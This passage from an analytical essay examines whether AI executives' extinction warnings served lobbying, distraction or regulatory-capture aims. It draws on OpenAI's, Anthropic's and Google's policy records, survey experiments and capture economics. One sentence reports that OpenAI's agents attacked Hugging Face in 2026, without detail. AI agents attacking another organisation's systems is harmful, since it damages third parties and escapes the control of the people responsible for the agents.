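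However, OpenAI's private statements did not exactly contradict Altman's public testimony. He told the Senate that current models needed no licence, and the company told EU officials that its current models were not high risk. The two positions differed on what governments should regulate. In Washington, Altman wanted to regulate powerful models themselves, while Montgomery wanted to regulate their uses. In Brussels, OpenAI had argued for something close to Montgomery's position, under which the hospital or employer using a model would bear most of the burden.

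The dates fit poorly with the theory that talk of extinction was meant to weaken the AI Act. OpenAI sent its paper before ChatGPT existed and eight months before the extinction statement. Chander thought the company had argued that AI was useful and benefited the public, which is how technology companies usually lobby. It apparently got much of what it wanted without appealing to fear.

Altman was blunter in person. On 24 May 2023, eight days after his Senate testimony, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, Perrigo (2023) reported. According to DW, he called the draft overregulation but said he had heard that lawmakers would pull it back. The European commissioner Thierry Breton accused him of "blackmail", Malay Mail (2023) reported. Altman then wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

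Altman had just asked the Senate for an agency with the power to close his company, yet he objected loudly to a milder law that the European Parliament was about to vote on. A company may reasonably refuse to operate where it can't obey the law, but this contrast is decent evidence that he preferred rules for future systems to rules for the ones OpenAI was selling.

### The argument that extinction talk diverts attention

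Many critics think the warnings drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public judges extreme risks, quotes the editorial and disputes it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned this complaint into a formal argument so that they could test its steps. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, so he has a stake in the answer. In their version, the argument begins by attributing four effects to talk of extinction:

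- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The next premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

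Swoboda and colleagues doubt all of them. They accept that funding for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. They also point out that executives in other industries dominated policy discussions long before anyone talked about AI and extinction, and that tobacco and energy executives usually did so by playing down danger.

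They dispute the claim about political leaders by pointing to legislation. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Finally, they argue that attention is not always zero-sum, and cite suggestive evidence that a focus on existential risk can increase attention to other risks.

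Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing about how companies framed the discussion. They find limited evidence that companies consistently steer it toward the future, and mention that in 2024 Google's Pichai called biased images from his company's AI "unacceptable". They concede that a company could distract people by talking only about systems that do not exist yet while playing down current harms. Altman and his co-authors came close to this in OpenAI's note of May 2023, where they mentioned the risks of current systems mainly to explain why those systems needed no special regulation.

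The formal version of the critics' case is also more ambitious than it needs to be. A critic could drop the claims about investment and hype and argue only that some officials spent time on superintelligence that they would otherwise have spent on, say, biased hiring software. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible, but how much occurred is an empirical question.

### Experiments on the public

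*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on frightening headlines, conducted between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

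The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk, in points on each scale. If those headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative. Because the researchers tested many hypotheses, some effects would look real by chance. The adjusted p-value corrects for this, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as solid evidence of an effect.

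| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of the headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
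| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one of the seven figures for immediate harms is negative. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought the impact of immediate harms would be smaller, a result that just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. This is the study's best evidence for distraction, but it disappeared in the larger third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results.

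Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. If the executives hoped to distract the public from bias and lost jobs, they seem to have failed.

The experiments have limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public heard about extinction for months in 2023. Rating scales also let a person be very worried about everything, but a voter may have to pick one issue, and a newspaper editor has to choose what goes on the front page.

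*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that talk of extinction influences the public much. In a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Executives may have chosen to warn of extinction because it let them look responsible without provoking voters to demand anything, but they would have needed to know in 2023 that voters would react this way, two years before the test appeared.

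### Effects on lawmakers

None of these experiments involved legislators, who are the people a company would most want to distract. A member of the public can worry about several dangers at once, but a Senate committee has limited staff and hearing days, so time it spends on one danger may well leave less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review of research on how people humanise chatbots, draws the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against a simple version of the distraction theory but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

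The available evidence about lawmakers is indirect. At Altman's hearing, senators asked many questions about current problems. Senator Amy Klobuchar described getting ChatGPT to write a tweet directing voters to a made-up polling place, and she also pressed Altman about local newspapers. Blackburn asked about songwriters, and Senator Alex Padilla about languages other than English. The hearing came before the extinction statement, but two weeks after the statement, the European Parliament still voted to require companies to disclose their use of copyrighted material.

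Lawmakers therefore did not drop current harms. They might have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction, but there is no way to know. The clearest case of a government prioritizing extreme risks was Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting can be expected to address a global danger, just as a climate summit focuses on warming rather than local air pollution.

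The companies' later actions are stronger evidence against the idea that they wanted to keep lawmakers busy with distant catastrophe. If they had, they should have welcomed a California legislator's bill that dealt almost entirely with catastrophe.

### OpenAI when the rules were binding

State senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for yearly outside audits. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violations caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

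The bill required no licence, so it was milder than the regime Altman had described to Kennedy, but OpenAI still opposed it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and might drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle national security matters. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision and that the bill mostly asked large companies to do what they had already promised.

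Kwon's case for federal regulation was reasonable, and Altman had always asked for a national agency. But Congress had passed no AI regulation in the fifteen months since Altman's testimony, so in practice OpenAI was choosing no binding rules over imperfect ones. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he feared it would burden California's companies and argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

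When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described the testimony as very different from his appearance two years earlier. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about requiring government approval before companies could release AI, Altman said it would be "disastrous", although in 2023 he had proposed such a requirement for the most capable models.

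Altman may have changed his mind because GPT-4 and its successors had not caused the harm he feared, although AI had also come much closer to the capability level at which he had said licences would be needed. Another explanation is that he tends to agree with the senators he is addressing. He proposed a regulatory agency in 2023, when they regretted having failed to regulate social media, and warned against excessive regulation in 2025, when they wanted to beat China. Someone who cares most about his reputation with lawmakers would behave this way whatever he believes about the risk of extinction.

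In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. In August, it urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had accepted similar European or federal ones. The legislature was then considering SB 53, Wiener's much less demanding successor to SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, which Newsom signed in September.

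Some of OpenAI's conduct toward supporters of SB 53 looked hostile. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small advocacy group that backed the bill, said OpenAI had served him with a subpoena demanding his private messages about it. OpenAI said the subpoena was part of its legal fight with Musk, whom it suspected of funding its critics. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who worked on the company's mission, wrote publicly that this did not seem great.

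Brockman's political donations are harder to reconcile with the warnings. In 2023 he co-wrote the note proposing international inspections. In August 2025 he and his wife, Anna, were among the first large backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation of AI. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a law requiring safety plans for the most powerful models. The couple also gave $25 million to a group supporting President Trump. These donations were personal, not OpenAI's, but Brockman is the company's president.

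On 9 September 2026 OpenAI changed direction and called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, which gave it new evidence of danger and a reason to calm angry senators. A national law could also replace stricter state laws, as OpenAI had wanted in 2025. Three weeks later it joined five other companies in signing a White House accord that includes outside audits, which Altman had proposed in 2023. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

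The steering explanation fits OpenAI fairly well, although the company seldom needed to talk about extinction to get what it wanted. It asked for strict rules while they were hypothetical, sought exceptions for the products it was selling, and opposed or declined to support the main state bills aimed at the dangers Altman had described. If it backs a specific national bill that would have delayed one of its own models, its call for national rules will be good evidence that it is sincere.

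### Anthropic's record

Anthropic did not support SB 1047 at first. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to remove a proposed state regulator from the bill and to stop the attorney general from suing companies before any harm had happened. Wiener accepted many of its requests. In August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

Critics can fairly say that Anthropic helped to weaken the bill. Its requests are also hard to reconcile with Amodei's 2023 testimony, in which he told the Senate that models should have to pass mandatory tests before release. He wanted the government to act before any harm, yet a year later Anthropic argued against letting California do much the same. He could reply that he had also told the Senate the science of testing was in its infancy, and that a state might easily have written the wrong tests into law.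 Still, Amodei sent the governor a letter that helped the amended bill's supporters, while OpenAI and Google opposed it.

In June 2025 Amodei argued in the New York Times against a Republican proposal to ban state AI regulation for ten years. He wanted a federal law requiring companies to be open about their safety measures. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, three weeks before Newsom signed it, and acknowledged that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. Anthropic would therefore have to change little to comply. The greater risk was political, because the Trump administration disliked state AI laws and Anthropic sold to the federal government.

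Anthropic also gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This put the company in direct opposition to the group Brockman was funding. The donation could serve Anthropic's interests too, by improving its reputation or helping to pass rules that its competitors would find harder to meet.

By 2026 Anthropic was supporting disclosure more readily than the pass-or-fail tests Amodei had once proposed, a softer position and a more convenient one for the company. It also signed the White House accord. But Anthropic has repeatedly backed binding rules that cover its own models when its main competitors would not, and this has made it enemies in Washington. An executive who had warned of catastrophe only to keep regulators away from his products would have had no reason to do this.

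### Google's record

Google DeepMind is hard to assess separately because Google does its lobbying. Like OpenAI, Google tried to move the burden of the EU AI Act onto the companies that apply AI to risky uses. It also opposed SB 1047. In July 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign. But Google complained that Europe's rules might slow AI development there.

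Hassabis's proposals in 2023 were less specific than Altman's licences or Amodei's tests. He suggested that the world needed something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a scientific body that reports to governments but cannot compel anyone to act. Google could easily have accepted such a panel, so his suggestion is weak evidence about his motives. Google's lobbying was much what one would expect from a large technology company if Hassabis had never mentioned extinction, and there is little sign that its lobbyists used his warning to get what they wanted.

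## Burdening competitors with costly rules

A company can benefit from asking for strict regulation of its own industry if the rules hurt its competitors more than they hurt it. Within weeks of Altman's Senate testimony, critics accused the AI executives of seeking this advantage.

### Why a company might want to be regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit the industry rather than to protect the public. He thought established companies would often prefer control over who may enter their market to a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

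Railroads used regulation against trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where the average railroad haul was longer, which is where trucks threatened the railroads least.

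Some of Stigler's evidence points the other way. In 1959 the government gave the smallest oil refineries import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Small companies have political influence too, and he thought they typically got better terms from governments than their size alone would have earned them.

Later writers have found Stigler's claim too sweeping. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago centre named after him, says he "overclaims" in his most famous sentence. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose views Conversable Economist (2022) summarises, points out that even useful rules can burden small companies more than large ones. Large drug makers can more easily afford the trials that prove a medicine safe. A sensible AI safety law might likewise favour OpenAI even if nobody planned it that way.

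*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyzes when a large company profits from raising its competitors' costs. The traditional way to drive out a competitor is to sell at a loss until it gives up, which costs the large company more than the smaller competitor. Raising the competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor survives, because the competitor produces less and the large company can charge more. Salop and Scheffman mention product standards and other government regulation as ways to do this, and note that a compulsory standard may exclude competitors while costing the large company almost nothing.

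In their model, one dominant company competes with many small ones. If the dominant company keeps its own output constant, the market price rises by:

rise in the small companies' marginal cost ÷ (1 + *ε* ÷ ((1 − *σ*) × *ε*ₛ))

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. *σ* is the dominant company's market share, *ε* measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and *ε*ₛ measures how strongly the small companies expand when it rises. The strategy is profitable if the price rises by more than the dominant company's own average cost does.

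Suppose the dominant company has 60 percent of the market, *ε* is 1 and *ε*ₛ is 2. The divisor is then 1 + 1 ÷ (0.4 × 2), or 2.25. A rule that adds $9 to the small companies' marginal cost raises the price by $9 ÷ 2.25, or $4. The dominant company gains if the rule adds less than $4 to its own average cost. It gains less if customers can easily do without the product.

This formula fits an AI licence poorly. Most of a licence's cost would be fixed. A start-up would pay for the lawyers and safety tests once, and answering another customer's question would cost no more than before. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost can still help a large company, but mainly by driving small competitors out of the market or discouraging them from entering it.

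Companies that want such a rule benefit from allies with better motives. As a government adviser in the 1970s, the economist Bruce Yandle noticed that industry representatives sometimes worried he would succeed in abolishing a costly rule. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this using laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol while legal sellers were closed. Politicians could then serve the bootleggers while appearing to serve only the Baptists. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

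### An example with compliance costs

Suppose a law makes every AI company spend $10 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $1 billion and 50 percent for a company earning $20 million, which would probably close.

The large company has also lost $10 million, and it gains from the law only if it earns more than that in profit from business its competitors lose. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue, it needs more than $50 million in new revenue. If ten companies earning $20 million each close and half of their business moves to the large company, its revenue rises by $100 million and its profit by $20 million, leaving it $10 million better off. If only two close, it gains $4 million in profit and ends up $6 million worse off.

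The large company therefore needs many small competitors whose customers would switch to it. But in 2023 many AI start-ups were paying to build their products on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI would have lost business if a law had driven those start-ups out.

Now suppose the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Company's revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
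|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million (1%) | $10 million (1%) |
| $600 million | $10 million (1.7%) | $10 million (1.7%) |
| $20 million | $10 million (50%) | Nothing |

With the exemption, the large company pays $10 million and its small competitors pay nothing, so the law helps the small companies compete. The large company still has an advantage of 0.7 percentage points over the company earning $600 million, but a difference that small is unlikely to drive anyone out of business.

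Some rules burden competitors in a way that an exemption based on revenue may not fix. OpenAI can shut down its chatbot because it controls the computers the model runs on, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot shut down copies on thousands of strangers' computers. A law requiring every developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model would in effect ban open-weight models, even those from a company as rich as Meta. Critics feared that SB 1047 would do this, and Senator Wiener amended the bill so that the requirement covered only copies under the developer's control.

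### The accusations of 2023

Three weeks after Altman's testimony, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused AI executives of being bootleggers. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) borrowed Yandle's terms but used Prohibition as his example. The Baptists, in his account, sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source projects. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and cited the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which he said left the biggest banks much bigger. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison in July on a podcast sponsored by his own firm.

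The comparison is not quite right, because bootleggers profit by breaking the law, whereas a licensed AI company would have the government's permission, more like Stigler's airlines. Andreessen is also inconsistent about people who both build AI and warn about it. He first puts chief executives among the bootleggers, but later describes some builders as Baptists who confess to a terrible deed so that people will think their work important, which is closer to the advertising explanation. He says that even sincere and correct campaigners can serve as cover for profiteers, but concedes that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits.

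Andreessen had his own interests. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups, which strict licensing might have hurt, and he sat on the board of Meta, which was releasing open-weight models. But his firm had also reportedly bought some OpenAI shares that spring, so it had a small stake in a company that licensing might have helped.

Andrew Ng made a similar accusation in an October interview with the Australian Financial Review. According to Business Insider, he said some large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source software, so "they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" but supported "thoughtful regulation".

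In December, Ng was more generous. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) accepted that some people who warn of extinction are sincere, but said large companies had an incentive to exaggerate the danger and "pull up the ladder" behind them. He preferred to regulate what people do with AI rather than how powerful it is, and compared it to an electric motor, which can drive a car or a weapons factory and isn't regulated by horsepower. He also wanted stricter duties for services with 100 million users than for those with 100, since large companies can cause more harm and more easily afford the paperwork.

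Ng runs AI Fund, which builds start-ups, and a company that teaches people about AI. Both would suffer if regulation or fear kept people out of the field, and he complained in his statement that talk of extinction was already discouraging students. But he had also helped found Google Brain and taught Altman at Stanford, so he knew the companies he was criticising better than most outsiders did.

In a post on X on 29 October, reproduced by DailyAI, Yann LeCun said that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He was replying to Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, and he accused Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. His complaint closely follows Yandle's theory, with the three scientists as the Baptists. LeCun worried that a few companies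 in California and China would control what everyone reads and watches.

Elsewhere LeCun blamed calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among leading companies that think only they can be trusted with AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. This is different from accusing them of cynicism, because an executive who thinks others will be reckless with a dangerous technology may sincerely want to keep them away from it and also profit from doing so.

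LeCun worked for Meta, which relied on open-weight models to compete with OpenAI and Google. Meta also had a far larger lobbying operation than OpenAI or Anthropic. In December, Meta and IBM formed an alliance to promote open development. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) reported that technology leaders were calling for regulation while lobbying for rules that favored them, but that they did not all want the same rules.

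Andreessen, Ng and LeCun identified a way for the executives to profit from licensing, but none of them produced a document or a witness showing that an executive had asked for licences for that reason.

### The leaked Google memo

The nearest thing to such a document is a leaked memo by a Google researcher. The newsletter SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May 2023, twelve days before Altman's Senate testimony, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). The newsletter did not name the researcher, but Fortune (2023) identified him as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and reported that the memo had circulated at Google in early April.

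Sernau argued that Google and OpenAI were too focused on each other to notice that open-source developers were overtaking both. In March someone had leaked LLaMA, a model Meta had meant for researchers. Within weeks people were running versions of it on laptops and improving it with a technique called LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of retraining the whole model. One improved version, Vicuna, cost about $300 to train and supposedly matched Google's chatbot, Bard. In a test of another version, Koala, people preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau asked who would pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good.

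The memo shows that at least one senior person at Google saw free models as a serious commercial threat just before the executives' most famous warnings. Anyone who wanted to block that threat had a motive to support licensing. But Sernau wanted Google to work with open-source developers and publish some small models itself. He did not suggest regulation, and he thought it impractical to prosecute individuals for using leaked models. The memo was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad wrote that they disagreed with it.

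Some of its evidence was weak. Vicuna's developers had used GPT-4 to grade the answers, a method Sernau himself called suspect. He was also wrong to think that large models were becoming a handicap. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their lead by building much more expensive ones, and many people were willing to pay for them.

### What Altman said about small companies

Altman had anticipated the accusation that he wanted regulation to shield OpenAI from competitors. He told the Senate in May 2023 that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, though they would still have to follow some rules. He also said regulation risked imposing burdens that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. Later that week he wrote on Twitter that regulatory capture was bad and that governments should not regulate models below a capability threshold. He, Brockman and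 Sutskever proposed the same exemption in their note of 22 May.

Altman could have said all this without meaning it, but the threshold he proposed would have spared the competitors that worried Sernau. He wanted licences only for systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Vicuna and Koala were far weaker. Such a rule would not have protected ChatGPT from free imitations in 2023.

The threshold might still have protected OpenAI from competitors later. Open-weight models improve every year, and one would eventually have become capable enough to require a licence. By then OpenAI would have had years of practice with the regulator, and officials might have been reluctant to license a model that nobody could recall. An executive could have wanted this for the long-term commercial advantage, or because he or she sincerely thought that such a model would be too dangerous to give away.

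Altman's later conduct fits the moat explanation badly. If he had wanted licences to hold back cheaper competitors, he should have wanted them most when those competitors caught up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best and alarmed American investors. Four months later Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

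OpenAI did try to turn the government against DeepSeek. In March 2025 it told the Trump administration that the Chinese state controlled DeepSeek, and suggested restrictions on Chinese models. This was an attempt to burden a competitor, but OpenAI based its argument on security and rivalry with China, and did not need to invoke the risk of extinction.

### What became law

Neither the United States nor the European Union has passed a law requiring a licence to build or release a powerful general-purpose AI model. Two members of Altman's audience, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. China requires companies to register many chatbots before offering them to the public, but the three companies played little part in creating that requirement.

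The state laws that did pass put most of the burden on large companies. California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, an amount of computing that few start-ups could afford. A smaller company that trains such a model has lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also has a $500 million threshold. These laws therefore apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large developers, but to almost no start-ups. They resemble Stigler's oil quotas and the example with the exemption.

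Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though it exempted smaller companies, which would not be expected of a company trying to crush start-ups. SB 1047 gave OpenAI a better opportunity to burden a competitor, since the bill's safety duties would have been awkward for Meta, which gave its models away. But OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Meta.

Open-weight developers have remained competitive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. By then, most of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which could have kept publishing them even if an American agency had required a licence.

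The question returned in the summer of 2026, when all three chief executives published proposals for regulating the most powerful models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares them:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.
- Hassabis wanted a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become a condition of selling a model.
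- Altman wanted an American-led international forum to certify countries and companies, with access to markets and to the best models as the reward for complying.

Amodei was again asking for something like the compulsory tests he had proposed in 2023, after two years in which Anthropic had mostly supported disclosure laws. Axios notes that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. All three men said they wanted the rules to cover only the most powerful models, so the effect on competition would depend on where officials set the threshold and whether they raised it as ordinary models improved.

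Hassabis's plan carries the clearest risk of capture, because the companies would pay for the body that judged them. Altman's plan would probably burden Chinese companies most, since the United States would lead the forum and could use market access against them. But Satya Nadella and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Google, praised Hassabis's proposal. They would be unlikely to praise it if they expected it to burden them more than Google, though large companies could all support a rule that kept new ones out.

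The Trump administration had intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These interventions were the closest the United States had come to requiring permission for a release, and they affected two of the companies that had supposedly wanted such a rule for their competitors.

### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about his fear of AI. Sacks said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups, and he repeated the accusation in 2026. He had co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, and the administration he served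 wanted to override state AI laws.

Amodei replied a week after the first attack. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

He was right about SB 53, the law Anthropic had endorsed. Anthropic might still have hoped it would burden competitors of its own size that were less prepared to publish safety plans, but the law's small fines would hardly affect Meta or Google.

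Sacks had a better point about state regulation in general. The Republican ban on state AI regulation that Amodei had opposed would also have blocked many laws that Anthropic did not help write, and some of those might well burden start-ups.

Anthropic has the most to gain against its competitors from controls on exports of advanced chips to China. It has supported these controls since 2023, and they cost it almost nothing. Salop and Scheffman would look for this combination in a profitable strategy. However, someone who feared that the Chinese government might misuse AI would want the same controls, and Anthropic gave up revenue in September 2025 when it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control.

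### Why a failed moat does not disprove the motive

The executives did not get the licensing rules they asked for, and the laws that passed mostly spare small companies. Some may still have wanted rules that would hold back competitors. The railroads wanted to stop trucks and got weight limits on them in the 1930s, but trucks went on to carry an immense amount of freight.

The executives' motives should be judged by what they expected when they spoke. In May 2023 several senators liked the idea of an AI agency, and Altman could not have known that Congress would do nothing or that Chinese companies would soon publish some of the best open-weight models. A licence might have looked like a more useful barrier to competitors in 2023 than it would have proved to be.

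Even if Congress had passed a licensing law and start-ups had closed, that would not have proved an intent to burden competitors either. The law might still have been an honest attempt at safety, with the side effect that Peltzman describes in drug regulation.

The best evidence would be private discussions of licensing from early 2023, especially any in which executives compared what it would cost their own company with what it would cost others. The founders' emails from Musk's lawsuit are mostly too old to help. Without such evidence, the best guide is what the executives did, which is stronger evidence against the moat explanation than the failure of licensing is. Altman proposed a threshold that spared the small competitors of 2023, and he turned against compulsory approval after a cheap competitor had caught up. Amodei accepted an exemption for small companies. Both men probably understood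 that licensing could help their companies, since critics repeatedly told them so, but there is little sign that they warned of extinction for that reason.

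## How much media attention the executives drove

The executives' warnings could have shaped public debate whether or not they meant them. Journalists wrote far more about AI in 2023 than in 2022, and much of the coverage was alarming. Altman was in the news very often, but that alone doesn't show that he, Amodei and Hassabis caused the coverage of extinction.

There is much better evidence on how often journalists quote the industry than on whether its warnings increased coverage or whether coverage changed public opinion. These are separate questions. A newspaper can quote Altman every day about new products and never mention extinction. It can also report his warning at length in a week when it would have written about AI anyway, and readers can finish the article without changing their minds.

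### Whom journalists quote

News about AI relied heavily on companies long before ChatGPT. Brennen and Nielsen studied eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a study from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. According to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60 percent of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

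Many of the academics journalists mentioned also had ties to companies. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 news outlets mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States between 1980 and September 2019. The 49 scholars with industry ties made up 16 percent of the group and had 18.3 percent of its academic citations, but they received 64.8 percent of the news mentions, about nine times as many per person as the others.

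Company press offices may explain part of this, since one British technology reporter told the researchers about getting at least one email about AI every day. Reporters short of time also go back to people who have given them good quotes before. However, technology companies had been hiring prominent academics for years and may have picked people who were already famous, in which case their fame led to the industry job rather than resulting from it.

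A more recent study, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people the newspaper quoted, 67 percent worked in commercial technology. Of the people it mentioned, 61 percent worked in commercial technology and only 3.5 percent came from civil society organisations. The newspaper called company employees "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

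Barakat does not give the number of articles, and three months of one newspaper is a small sample. Her figure is twice the British one from 2018, but the two studies covered different countries and counted sources differently, so the difference doesn't show that industry's share had doubled.

Opinion pages may depend less on companies. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, company employees 15, politicians 14 and members of nongovernmental organisations 10, and the other 4 had authors from both companies and universities. One of the most vocal academics in the Swedish debate was Max Tegmark, who helped start the March 2023 letter calling for a pause.

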